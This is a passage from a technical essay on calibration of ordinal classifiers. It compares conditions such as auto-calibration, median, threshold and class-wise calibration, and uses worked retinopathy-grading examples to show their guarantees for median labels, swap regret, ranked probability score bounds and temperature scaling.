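Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day because they may group the days differently. In Gopalan and Hu's example, one says 60% and the other says 30%. Similarly, two auto-calibrated models may give one photograph different grades, and each grade can be the best one for somebody who sees only that model's forecast.

The proof doesn't depend on absolute error. With any other loss table, the label with the lowest expected loss under an auto-calibrated forecast is still the best one for a rule that sees only the forecast. One set of probabilities can therefore serve a clinic that uses the median and another that wants to guard against low grades. But training a model directly for this kind of calibration requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, according to *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao,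 Kim and colleagues, 2021).

### Correct average probabilities for each issued label

Someone who uses only the median label doesn't need all of that. Derr and colleagues define a weaker condition, *distribution calibration with respect to a property*, where a property is any feature of a distribution, such as its mean or median. For the median, the condition groups cases by the median label of their forecast. For all labels a and y, among the cases with median label a, the share whose true label is y must equal their average forecast probability of y.

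On a five-label scale, the weaker condition fixes at most 20 numbers, four for each issued label, whereas auto-calibration fixes four for each distinct forecast. Auto-calibration implies the weaker condition because probabilities that are right for each forecast stay right when averaged over several forecasts.

The weaker condition is enough to make a the right label for its group, because a mixture of distributions with the same median has that median too. Every forecast that leads to label a satisfies

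F_(a−1) < 1/2 ≤ F_a

with F_0 equal to 0. An average of numbers below 1/2 is below 1/2, and an average of numbers that are at least 1/2 is at least 1/2. The average of these forecasts therefore also has median label a. By assumption, this average is the true distribution of labels in the group, so a is the median label of the true distribution.

Some other properties of a distribution can change when distributions that share the same value are mixed. The lowest expected loss is 0 for a forecast that is certain of label 1 and for one that is certain of label 5, but it is 2 for their equal mixture. Derr and colleagues call the required condition "convex level sets", which means that any mixture of distributions with the same value of the property also has that value.

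Resin and colleagues give a more general reason why the median has this feature. The expected loss of a label under a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its expected losses under the individual distributions. If label a has the lowest expected loss under each distribution, it also has the lowest under the mixture. The same argument applies to the mode, the quantiles and anything else that minimises an expected loss.

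Distribution calibration with respect to the median has a second benefit, a correct estimate of the loss for each issued label. With a fixed, the expected loss is a weighted sum of probabilities, so averaging the forecasts and averaging the predicted losses give the same result:

average predicted loss in group a = Σ_y (average p_y)·|a − y| = Σ_y (true share of y)·|a − y|

The last expression is the actual average loss. So before any specialist has checked the images, a hospital could estimate how far its "moderate" grades are from the true ones on average, and do the same for each of the other grades.

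Zhao and colleagues introduced a related condition called *decision calibration*. Derr and colleagues use a modified version, which requires the predicted average loss over all cases to match the actual average for every loss function in a chosen set. They connect it with fair insurance, in which an insurer who charges each user the predicted loss as a premium and pays out the actual loss breaks even in the long run. Distribution calibration with respect to the median implies this condition for absolute error, and the proof by Derr and colleagues gives the stronger result that the estimated loss is right for each label.

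### Median calibration and swap regret

A forecast satisfies *median calibration* if each label a is a median of the true labels among the cases issued a. This means that at most half of those cases have a true label below a and at most half have one above it, but it does not require any of the forecast probabilities to be right.

This condition is equivalent to having no *swap regret*, the loss that someone could save by replacing each issued label, wherever it was issued, with one fixed other label. The replacement can be different for each issued label, so the person might change every 2 to 1 and every 5 to 4. As a formula, swap regret is the sum over a of

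(share of cases issued a) × (average loss of a on them − lowest average loss of any single label on them)

The proof treats the cases issued each label separately. For the cases issued label a, the average loss of any label b is its expected loss under the distribution of their true labels, which is lowest when b is a median of that distribution. Replacing a therefore cannot reduce the loss if and only if a is such a median. No term in the sum can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when this holds for every issued label. Derr and colleagues prove the same equivalence for every property that minimises an expected loss. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, define the calibration error of median predictions as their swap regret under absolute error.

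Swap regret is a stricter test than *external regret*, which is the loss one could save by giving every case the same label. Suppose a model gives label 1 to half of the cases, whose true label is 2, and label 5 to the other half, whose true label is 4. Its average error is one step. No single label does better, since labels 2, 3 and 4 would also have an average error of one step, and labels 1 and 5 would have an average error of two. The external regret is therefore zero. But changing every 1 to 2 and every 5 to 4 would remove all the errors, so the swap regret is one step.

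The same example shows why each issued label needs to be checked separately. Over all cases together, half of the true labels lie above the issued label and half below it, as a median requires. Resin and colleagues call this pooled condition, applied to every quantile, *unconditional quantile calibration*. They use *quantile calibration* to mean that the condition holds within each group of cases with the same predicted quantile. At the level 1/2, this is median calibration. *Probabilistic calibration*, a common check on forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, implies only the pooled condition.

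The median label minimizes expected absolute error for any increasing numbers assigned to the categories, so the spacing between those numbers affects the amount of swap regret but not whether it is zero.

However, median calibration doesn't make the predicted loss accurate. If a model gives label 2 probability 1 for everyone, and the true frequencies of labels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, then label 2 is the correct median. But the model predicts zero error, while the average error is 0.6 steps.

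A correct loss estimate doesn't imply zero swap regret either. Derr and colleagues show this with squared loss and two outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it rains. So the predicted average loss is right even in a desert, where changing every 50% to a much lower number would remove most of the loss.

Median calibration also covers only one use of the forecasts. If a clinic considers grading too low four times as bad as grading too high, it needs the label at which F_k reaches 4/5, and that label may be a poor choice even if the medians are right. Auto-calibration does not have this limit. For two labels, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that a forecast is calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts it has swap regret, whatever decision they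 face. Derr and colleagues prove a similar result for more labels, under the mild assumption that the model uses finitely many forecasts. They show that a forecast is auto-calibrated if, for every yes-or-no decision that minimises an expected loss, the average probabilities are right both among the cases that get a yes and among those that get a no.

### Threshold calibration predicts the loss but doesn't fix the labels

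*Threshold calibration* seems suited to ordered labels because absolute error counts the thresholds that separate the predicted label from the true one. It requires, for each k separately, that among cases with the same F_k, a share F_k have label k or lower. For retinopathy, the forecast probabilities of "moderate at worst" must match the observed frequencies, as must those for the other three thresholds.

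The predicted average loss is then correct. The median label's answer at threshold k is "yes" if F_k is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise, so all cases with the same F_k get the same answer. Among those cases, the answer is wrong with frequency min(F_k, 1 − F_k), as predicted. Averaging these frequencies over all cases and summing over the thresholds gives the predicted average loss.

It might seem that the labels must be the best ones too, because every answer is the more frequent one among cases with the same F_k. But an invented example with two equally frequent forecasts shows that this isn't so:

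| Forecast | F_1, F_2 | True distribution | G_1, G_2 | Median label | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.40, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.45 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | | | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Here G_k is conditional on the forecast. F_1 is 0.40 in both rows, and the average of the two values of G_1 is also 0.40. F_2 equals G_2 in both rows. The forecasts are therefore threshold calibrated, and the predicted average loss of 0.725 is correct. But changing label 2 to label 1 reduces the average loss on the cases labeled 2 from 0.90 to 0.50, and the overall average from 0.725 to 0.525.

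The error is at threshold 1. "No" is the better answer for all cases with an F_1 of 0.40 taken together, but "yes" is better for those that also have an F_2 of 0.80. Threshold calibration allows this because it constrains each cumulative probability separately. Someone who sees the issued label can exploit the error, since the label depends on both probabilities. The overall loss estimate is correct because two errors cancel out, with the predicted loss 0.30 too low for label 2 and 0.30 too high for label 3.

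Resin and colleagues constructed a similar case to show that threshold calibration doesn't imply quantile calibration. It has three forecasts:

| Share of cases | Forecast | True distribution | Median label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 2 |

The true distribution for cases issued label 2 averages 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. For this group, label 2 has an expected loss of 0.85 and label 3 has 0.65, so there is swap regret again. This regret depends on the tie-breaking rule. The first forecast's cumulative probability is exactly 1/2 at label 1, and the third's is exactly 1/2 at label 2. If a clinic takes the upper median, it issues labels 2 and 3 for these forecasts, and there is no swap regret. The two-forecast example has no ties, so changing the tie-breaking rule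 would not remove its swap regret.

Under threshold calibration, the median label gives the best answer at each threshold k for anyone who sees only F_k. Its average loss is therefore at least as low as that of any rule whose answer at threshold k depends on F_k alone. Such rules include giving everyone the same label and replacing the cut-off of 1/2 with a different one. Threshold calibration thus rules out external regret but not swap regret. It is also sufficient for someone who uses the relevant F_k to make a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refer patients with moderate disease or worse.

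Isotonic calibration, which Resin and colleagues mention, is weaker than auto-calibration but implies both threshold and quantile calibration. It would therefore give zero swap regret and a correct overall loss estimate.

### Conditions that ignore the order of the labels

Most work on classifiers with more than two classes uses calibration conditions that treat the classes as unordered, and the names of these conditions vary between papers. Resin and colleagues list papers that call auto-calibration "canonical calibration" and class-wise calibration "marginal calibration", and they found "top-label calibration" used for two different conditions. Zhao and colleagues call auto-calibration "distribution calibration". *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* also gives "threshold calibration" a second meaning, using it for a condition on forecasts of continuous outcomes that is meant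 to ensure accurate loss predictions for decisions that depend on a cutoff.

*Confidence calibration* concerns only the most probable class. When the forecast gives its top class probability m, that class must be correct in a fraction m of cases. The paper that introduced the condition called it "perfect calibration", but it is weak. In the example from Resin and colleagues with the forecast 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the mode is wrong but the median label happens to be right. If the true frequencies for this forecast are instead 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the probability of the top class is still right, but the median label is wrong too. The median rule picks label 2, which never occurs and has an average loss of 1.0 instead of the predicted 0.7. Label 3 would have an average loss of 0.8.

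A stricter version checks the confidence separately for each top class, but this doesn't help in this example, where the top class is always the same. Resin and colleagues also introduce *modal calibration*, which requires that, among cases with the same top class, that class is the one that occurs most often. Modal calibration makes the top class the optimal label under zero-one loss, just as median calibration makes the median optimal under absolute error, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the median.

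*Class-wise calibration* covers all the classes, but one at a time. For each label y, among cases with the same p_y, a share p_y must have label y. Consider again the six equally frequent orderings of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which all have median label 2. This time, move 0.10 of true probability from label 3 to label 1 for three of the forecasts, and from label 1 to label 3 for the other three:

| Forecast | True distribution | True median |
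|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 | 3 |

Each probability for label 1 appears in two forecasts, and it is 0.10 too low in one and 0.10 too high in the other. The same holds for label 3, and the probabilities for label 2 are all correct. The forecasts are therefore class-wise calibrated, but the median rule gives the first and last the wrong label. Correcting these two labels would reduce the average loss from 0.667 to 0.633.

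Swap regret is nevertheless zero, because every case gets label 2, and 2 is the median of the three true labels, which are equally frequent overall. Someone who sees the forecasts and has past records can improve on these labels, but seeing only the labels isn't enough. Zero swap regret is therefore a weaker guarantee than being the best rule based on the forecast.

Nor does class-wise calibration always give zero swap regret. In another invented example, a quarter of the cases receive the first forecast, half receive the second, and a quarter receive the third:

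| Share of cases | Forecast | True distribution | Median label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.48, 0.15, 0.37 | 0.48, 0, 0.52 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 | 0, 0.45, 0.55 | 3 |

Each class's forecast probabilities match its true frequencies. For example, label 2 has a forecast probability of 0.15 in the last two rows, and its true frequency over those rows is also 0.15. But 52% of the cases assigned label 2 have true label 1, so assigning label 1 to the whole group would lower its average loss from 0.89 to 0.85.

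With three labels, class-wise calibration implies threshold calibration, since F_1 is p_1 and F_2 is 1 − p_3. The predicted average loss is therefore right. With four labels, the implication can fail because F_2 is the sum of two probabilities, and each can be calibrated without their sum being calibrated. Resin and colleagues give an example with four equally frequent forecasts, each assigning 0.4 to one label and 0.2 to each of the others. The forecasts are class-wise calibrated but not threshold calibrated. Their median labels are all correct, but the predicted average loss is 0.9 and the actual average loss is 1.0.

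*Marginal calibration*, the weakest condition in common use, requires the average forecast probability of each label over all cases to equal the label's overall frequency. Adding up the probabilities then gives the right counts, but this guarantees nothing about individual labels. If half of the cases have true label 1 and half have true label 3, a model that is certain of 3 for the first half and of 1 for the second is marginally calibrated, but every label it predicts is two steps off.

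### Correct labels from incorrect probabilities

None of these kinds of calibration is necessary for a correct label. Label a is a median of the true distribution if and only if

G_(a−1) ≤ 1/2 ≤ G_a

with G_0 equal to 0. The forecast therefore leads to a best label whenever each F_k is on the same side of 1/2 as G_k. In fact only the two thresholds next to the issued label matter, because cumulative probabilities never decrease along the scale. If G_(a−1) is at most 1/2, all the earlier ones are too, and if G_a is at least 1/2, so are all the later ones.

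Suppose the true distribution is 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the forecast is 0.10, 0.80, 0.09 and 0.01. The true cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, and the forecast ones are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99. The forecast cumulative probabilities are all too extreme, but none is on the wrong side of 1/2, so the median label is 2 under both distributions. However, the predicted expected loss is 0.21, while the actual expected loss is 0.70. This overconfidence doesn't affect the choice of grade, but it could badly mislead someone who uses the predicted loss to decide which images a specialist should check.

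The two-label version of this condition is familiar from work on classification. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) explains that classification can be easier than estimating probabilities because it only requires knowing where the true probability exceeds 1/2. If the probability varies widely between inputs but always stays above 1/2, the best label never changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) similarly explains that, for other cut-offs, calibration at the cut-off is enough for the decision, because any other score value only needs to be identified as above or below it.

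With more than two labels, the cumulative probabilities must be on the correct side of 1/2. Overconfidence in the class probabilities can therefore be harmful even if it preserves their ranking. Suppose the true distribution is 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and a model squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to 1. Label 1 is still the most probable, so predicting the mode gives the same label. But the probability of label 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the median label drops from 2 to 1.

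The same-side condition's guarantee depends on what G_k is conditional on. If the condition holds with G_k conditional on the whole input, the median label is the Bayes rule. If it holds with G_k conditional on the forecast, the median label is the best label for a rule that sees only the forecast. If G_k is conditional on the issued label, the inequality above is median calibration. Each condition implies the next, because a mixture of distributions that share a median also has that median.

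The table lists what each condition guarantees for the median label under absolute error on a scale with three or more labels. With two labels, threshold calibration and class-wise calibration are both equivalent to auto-calibration. "No" means the condition alone does not provide the guarantee, although a particular model may still do well.

| Condition on the forecast | Best among which rules | Zero swap regret | Correct estimate of average loss |
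|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities given the whole input | all rules that use the input | yes | yes, for each input |
| Same side of 1/2, given the whole input | all rules that use the input | yes | no |
| Auto-calibration | rules that see only the forecast | yes | yes, for each forecast |
| Same side of 1/2, given the forecast | rules that see only the forecast | yes | no |
| Distribution calibration with respect to the median | rules that see only the issued label | yes | yes, for each issued label |
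| Median calibration | rules that see only the issued label | yes | no |
| Threshold calibration | rules whose answer at threshold k depends only on F_k | no | yes, over all cases together |
| Class-wise calibration | with three labels, the same as for threshold calibration; with more, no guarantee | no | only with three labels |
| Confidence calibration | no guarantee | no | no |
| Marginal calibration | no guarantee | no | no |

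## What errors in the probabilities cost

Errors in the forecast change the median label only when they put some F_k on the wrong side of 1/2. The increase in expected absolute error then depends on how far the true probability is from 1/2.

### Excess risk, threshold by threshold

The *excess risk* of a rule is its risk minus the risk of a stated best rule. For a single case, the excess loss is the expected loss of the label the rule issues minus the lowest expected loss of any label.

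The error probabilities of the two answers at threshold k, G_k and 1 − G_k, differ by |2G_k − 1|, so the worse answer adds that much to the expected loss. The median label gives the worse answer wherever the forecast and the truth disagree about which answer is more likely:

excess loss = the sum of |2G_k − 1| over the thresholds where F_k and G_k fall on opposite sides of 1/2

An F_k of exactly 1/2 counts as above 1/2, and a G_k of exactly 1/2 adds nothing, whichever side F_k is on. Pedregosa and colleagues prove this formula for any rule that turns K − 1 ordered scores into a label. The formula gives the excess over the Bayes rule if G_k is conditional on the whole input, or over the best rule that uses only the forecast if G_k is conditional on the forecast.

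The thousand images that all received the same forecast are an example of the second kind. Their forecast cumulative probabilities are 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.92, and the true ones are 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88. Only the second pair, 0.65 and 0.45, falls on opposite sides of 1/2, so the excess loss is |2 × 0.45 − 1| = 0.10 steps. This is the difference between the loss for label 2 (1.22 steps) and the loss for label 3 (1.12 steps).

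The formula also leads to a bound in terms of the forecast errors. If F_k and G_k are on opposite sides of 1/2, then G_k is at least as far from F_k as it is from 1/2, and |2G_k − 1| is at most 2|F_k − G_k|. Therefore

excess loss ≤ 2 × (|F_1 − G_1| + … + |F_(K−1) − G_(K−1)|)

The sum in brackets is the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between the two distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Moving 0.10 of probability from label 1 to label 2 takes 0.10 of work, and moving it to label 5 takes 0.40. For two labels, the bound reduces to the standard result that the excess risk is at most twice the average absolute error of the estimated probability. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) starts from this result.

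For the thousand images the distance is 0.49, so the bound is 0.98, nearly ten times the actual excess. But no smaller multiple of the distance would work for every forecast. Suppose the forecast probabilities are 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 and the true ones are 0.49, 0, 0, 0, 0.51. The median label is 1, with an expected loss of 2.04, while label 5 has an expected loss of 1.96. The excess is therefore 0.08, exactly twice the distance of 0.04.

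### The ranked probability score

Nobody can compute the distance directly, because G_k is unknown. The ranked probability score uses the observed outcome instead. It sums the squared differences between each F_k and an outcome that is 1 if the true label is k or lower and 0 otherwise. With two labels, this is the Brier score, the squared error of a single probability. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* describes the general version as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. Some authors, including Galdran (2023) in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, divide the sum by K − 1.

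The true label is k or lower with probability G_k, so the expected score at threshold k is

G_k(1 − F_k)² + (1 − G_k)F_k² = (F_k − G_k)² + G_k(1 − G_k)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best achievable score is the sum of G_k(1 − G_k), and the excess over it is the sum of (F_k − G_k)². The excess is zero only if every F_k is correct, so a forecaster gets the best score only by reporting the true probabilities. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

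A sum of K − 1 numbers is at most the square root of K − 1 times the sum of their squares. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) Applying it to the errors |F_k − G_k|, and then averaging over cases, gives

average excess risk ≤ 2 × √((K − 1) × average excess score)

The averaging step works because the average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The same bound follows from a theorem by Pedregosa and colleagues about surrogate losses, which are smoother losses used in place of absolute error during training. With five labels, an average excess score of 0.01 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.40 steps. Reducing the score to a quarter of that, 0.0025, halves the bound to 0.20 steps.

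### Why the score is a sensible target

The score makes a good training target because it changes smoothly with the forecast. The error of the issued label, by contrast, stays constant until some F_k crosses 1/2 and then jumps. The score can also be computed from only one observed label per case. The unavoidable part of the score is the same for any two models compared on the same cases, so the difference between their average scores estimates the difference between their average squared errors, although neither error is known.

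Measures of calibration error lack this feature. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) describes n cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who reports every true probability gets a large measured calibration error, because each forecast occurs once and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. A forecaster who always reports 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Sorting the forecasts into bins reduces the problem, but the ranking of models can then depend on the bins. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, models with a better logarithmic score had lower calibration error with 2,000 bins but higher error with 20.

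The Brier score for separate labels and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, are also strictly proper and in common use, but both ignore the order of the labels. In Galdran's example, the true label is 1, and two forecasts give labels 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities ¼, ¾, 0 and ¼, 0, ¾. The two forecasts have the same Brier score and the same logarithmic score. The ranked probability score is 0.56 for the first and 1.13 for the second, because the second puts the misplaced probability twice as far from the true label.

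Most classifiers train on the logarithmic score. A small excess in this score also guarantees a small excess risk, but the guarantee is weaker. By Pinsker's inequality, the excess risk is at most (K − 1) × √(2 × excess logarithmic score). Pedregosa and colleagues prove a tighter bound for models with a separate logarithmic penalty at each threshold, and they show by a counterexample that it fails for the ordinary logarithmic score. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the true label is certain to be 1, and the forecast gives labels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.475, 0.0125 and 0.5125. The median label is 3, so the excess risk is 2. The tighter formula gives 1.73, which is too low. The bounds from Pinsker's inequality and the ranked probability score both hold, at 2.44 and 2.08 respectively.

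Galdran compared the ranked probability score, the Brier score and the logarithmic score on two medical grading tasks, one with three grades of aortic valve narrowing and one with five grades of retinopathy. For each score, Galdran removed the worst-scoring test cases step by step and measured how quickly the grading errors among the remaining cases fell. A summary of the remaining error, where lower is better, was 2.68 on the heart images for the ranked probability score, 3.76 for the Brier score and 3.62 for the logarithmic score. On the retinal images, the figures were 1.99, 2.84 and 2.67 in the same order. This is fair evidence that the ranked probability score can be used to identify cases with large ordinal errors. It is weaker evidence about which model to choose, because Galdran graded each image by its most probable label and used the scores to sort cases within one model's output.

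Galdran also objects that the score favours symmetric forecasts. If the true label is 2, the forecast 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 scores better (0.18) than the forecast 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 (0.205), although the second gives the true label more probability. Galdran proposes adding up the absolute differences and then squaring the total, which did slightly better in the same experiments. But the new score is not proper. If the true distribution is 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, the expected score before division by K − 1 is 0.744 for a truthful forecast and 0.60 for one that is certain of label 2. Training on the new score would therefore encourage false certainty, which seems a worse fault than an odd ranking of two forecasts in a single case.

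### Why the bound is often loose

Every error in F_k adds to the excess score, but an error adds to the excess risk only if it puts F_k and G_k on opposite sides of 1/2. The amount it adds then depends on how far G_k is from 1/2, not on how far F_k is. If the true value G_k is 0.45, an F_k of 0.95 adds the same excess risk as an F_k of 0.51.

The two square-root steps add more slack. The first is exact only if the errors are equally large at all thresholds, and the second only if all cases have the same excess score. Real errors tend to be uneven, since a model may do well on clear photographs and badly on blurred ones. A model with a better score can therefore produce worse labels than another model if its remaining errors are in probabilities near 1/2. Anyone choosing between two models for median labels should also compare the average absolute error of those labels.

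### Margins

If every G_k is further from 1/2 than the forecast error |F_k − G_k|, no F_k crosses and nothing is lost. More generally, the loss is small if few cases have a G_k near 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov express this for two labels with a *margin condition*, which can be applied at each threshold:

the share of cases with 0 < |G_k − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^α, for every t above 0

Here C is a constant, and a larger α means that fewer cases lie close to 1/2. With α = 0 the condition rules out almost nothing. If the values of G_k are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition holds with α = 1 and C = 2.

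Suppose that no F_k is ever off by more than ε. Only cases with a G_k within ε of 1/2 can then get a wrong answer, and each wrong answer costs at most 2ε. Their share is at most C·ε^α, so over all thresholds

average excess risk ≤ 2(K − 1)·C·ε^(1+α)

With five labels, α = 1, C = 2 and a largest error of 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.04 steps. Without the margin condition, the bound is 0.40. When the condition holds with α = 1, halving the largest error divides the bound by four.

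A limit on the largest error is a strong assumption, since a few photographs may have very poor forecasts. Audibert and Tsybakov also prove a version that uses the mean squared error. When it is summed over the thresholds, the average excess risk is at most a constant times the average excess score to the power (1 + α)/(2 + α). The power is 1/2 for α = 0, as in the general bound, and 2/3 for α = 1. If the excess score falls by a factor of 100, the bound falls by a factor of 10 for α = 0 and about 22 for α = 1.

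The most favourable case is one where no G_k lies within t_0 of 1/2, except exactly at it. The excess risk at each threshold is then at most the share of cases with an error above t_0, which is at most the mean squared error divided by t_0². The total excess risk is therefore at most the average excess score divided by t_0². For t_0 = 0.2 and an average excess score of 0.0025, this gives a bound of 0.06 steps instead of 0.20.

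Such a gap is unlikely for most ordinal scales. Retinopathy gets worse gradually, so there will be eyes for which "moderate at worst" is about as likely as not. Audibert and Tsybakov show that α can't exceed 1 if the true probability varies smoothly enough with the inputs, crosses 1/2 somewhere among them, and the inputs have no gaps or thin regions. For a disease that progresses continuously, α = 1 is therefore about the largest value one can reasonably assume.

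A *plug-in* rule estimates the probabilities first and then picks a label. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that, with a margin condition, the excess risk of plug-in rules can fall as fast as the problem allows as the training data grow. In some special problems it falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. Without a margin condition it may fall slowly, which some researchers took as a reason to learn the labels directly.

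Kotłowski and Słowiński, in *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, assume that raising any input, such as a job candidate's experience, never makes a higher label less likely. They estimate the probability at each threshold with the best-fitting function that satisfies this assumption. As the data grow, the mean squared error of each estimate goes to zero, and the risk of the resulting label approaches that of the Bayes rule. The result requires inputs that are spread out enough to compare. In their counterexample, all cases lie on a diagonal where a gain in one input always comes with a loss in the other, so no case ranks above another and the rule remains wrong half the time no matter how much data there is.

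### Overconfidence and temperature

Suppose the true distribution for a case is 0.46, 0.24, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the median label is 2. A neural network usually produces its probabilities with a *softmax*, a function that exponentiates the network's raw scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Dividing the raw scores by a *temperature* T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes the forecast more confident, while a temperature above 1 makes it less confident.

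The table shows what happens if the network has the right probabilities at T = 1 and someone changes the temperature.

| T | F_1 | F_2 | Mode | Median label | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 0.130 |

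At T = 0.5, F_1 rises from 0.46 to about 0.70 and the median label moves to 1. The excess loss is only |2 × 0.46 − 1| = 0.08, because the true probability was already close to 1/2. The Wasserstein-1 bound is 1.14, and the score-based bound is 1.29. The error in the probabilities harms the predicted loss much more than the choice of label, since the predicted loss falls to less than half of the actual loss.

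At T = 2 the probabilities are clearly wrong, but the label stays the same, so the expected loss does not increase. At T = 4 the forecast is so flat that the median label moves towards the middle of the scale. This raises the expected loss by 0.40, five times the increase from the overconfident forecast, because the true value of G_2 is 0.70 and "yes" was fairly likely to be correct.

The mode is 1 at every temperature. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of the most probable label. It can, however, change the median label, which in this example moves to 1 when T falls below about 0.87 and to 3 when T exceeds about 3.2. A team that adjusts the temperature to improve its probabilities, and checks only that the accuracy of the most probable label is unchanged, may therefore alter many of the grades it issues without noticing.

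### Small calibration errors and sudden changes of label

The exact guarantees require exact calibration, but real forecasts are at best approximately calibrated, and Derr and colleagues warn that some of the guarantees then fail. If the average forecast for a group of cases is slightly off, a feature that varies smoothly with the distribution, such as the mean, is also only slightly off, but a discrete feature, such as the median label, can be completely wrong. In the earlier example with half the probability at each end of the scale, an error of 0.01 moves the median label from 5 to 1.

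The expected loss doesn't jump in the same way. For any fixed label, replacing one distribution with another changes the expected loss by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, since moving the true label by one step changes the size of the mistake by at most one. The issued label has the lowest expected loss under the forecast. Under the true distribution, its expected loss can be higher by at most the distance between the forecast and the true distribution, and another label's can be lower by at most the same amount, so the other label can be better by at most twice that distance. Derr and colleagues use an argument of this form to show that small calibration errors imply small swap regret for decisions with a bounded loss, even if the decisions are discrete.

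The argument also works for groups of cases. For all the cases given label a, let D be the Wasserstein-1 distance between their average forecast and the true distribution of their labels. Replacing a with another label reduces the average loss by at most 2D steps, and the predicted average loss is off by at most D.

Two similar models may therefore give the same photograph very different grades, although both grades have nearly the same expected loss. The difference still matters to a patient whose record changes from one end of the scale to the other, so a clinic might reasonably ask a specialist to review such cases.

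A forecast can be close to a perfectly calibrated one and still lead to wrong decisions, so its error should be measured against the true frequency of the outcome given that forecast. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which the forecast chance of rain is 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would produce a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% every day. But someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong decision every day. The bound still holds, because each forecast is about 50 percentage points from the true frequency on the days with that forecast.

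For ordered labels, limiting swap regret requires comparing each F_k with the true distribution given the full forecast or given the issued label. It is not enough to compare each F_k with the frequency among cases that share that F_k and add up the average gaps over the thresholds. Those gaps are all zero under threshold calibration, which can still leave swap regret.

One remedy for the umbrella problem is to add random noise to the forecast before using it. If the noise is much larger than 0.01 percentage points, the decisions in the example become coin tosses and are right on about half the days. Hartline and colleagues show that if a forecast is at distance ε from a calibrated one, suitable noise gives it an average calibration error of order √ε, and that no method of adjusting the individual forecasts can guarantee a better order. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026)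 also derives guarantees for decisions from a smooth measure of calibration, provided the forecasts include random noise. The drawback for medical grades is that the same photograph could get a different grade each time.

Another approach is to compare the forecast only with corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) cites a result for two outcomes that such a correction can reduce the average loss by at most twice an error measured over intervals of forecasts. In the umbrella example, that error is about 0.25, because the forecast is 50.01% on half the days and it never rains on those days. An order-preserving correction can't swap the two forecasts, but it can replace both with the same number. The decision is then right on half the days, which reduces the average loss by 0.5, almost exactly the limit.

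## Why a calibrated forecast can still give a poor label

Suppose 60% of cases have label 1, the other 40% have label 5, and the inputs determine the label. A model that ignores the inputs and always forecasts probabilities of 0.6, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 for labels 1 to 5 is auto-calibrated, because the labels occur with those frequencies. Its median label is always 1, which is four steps off in 40% of cases, so the average error is 1.6 steps. A rule that used the inputs could make no errors.

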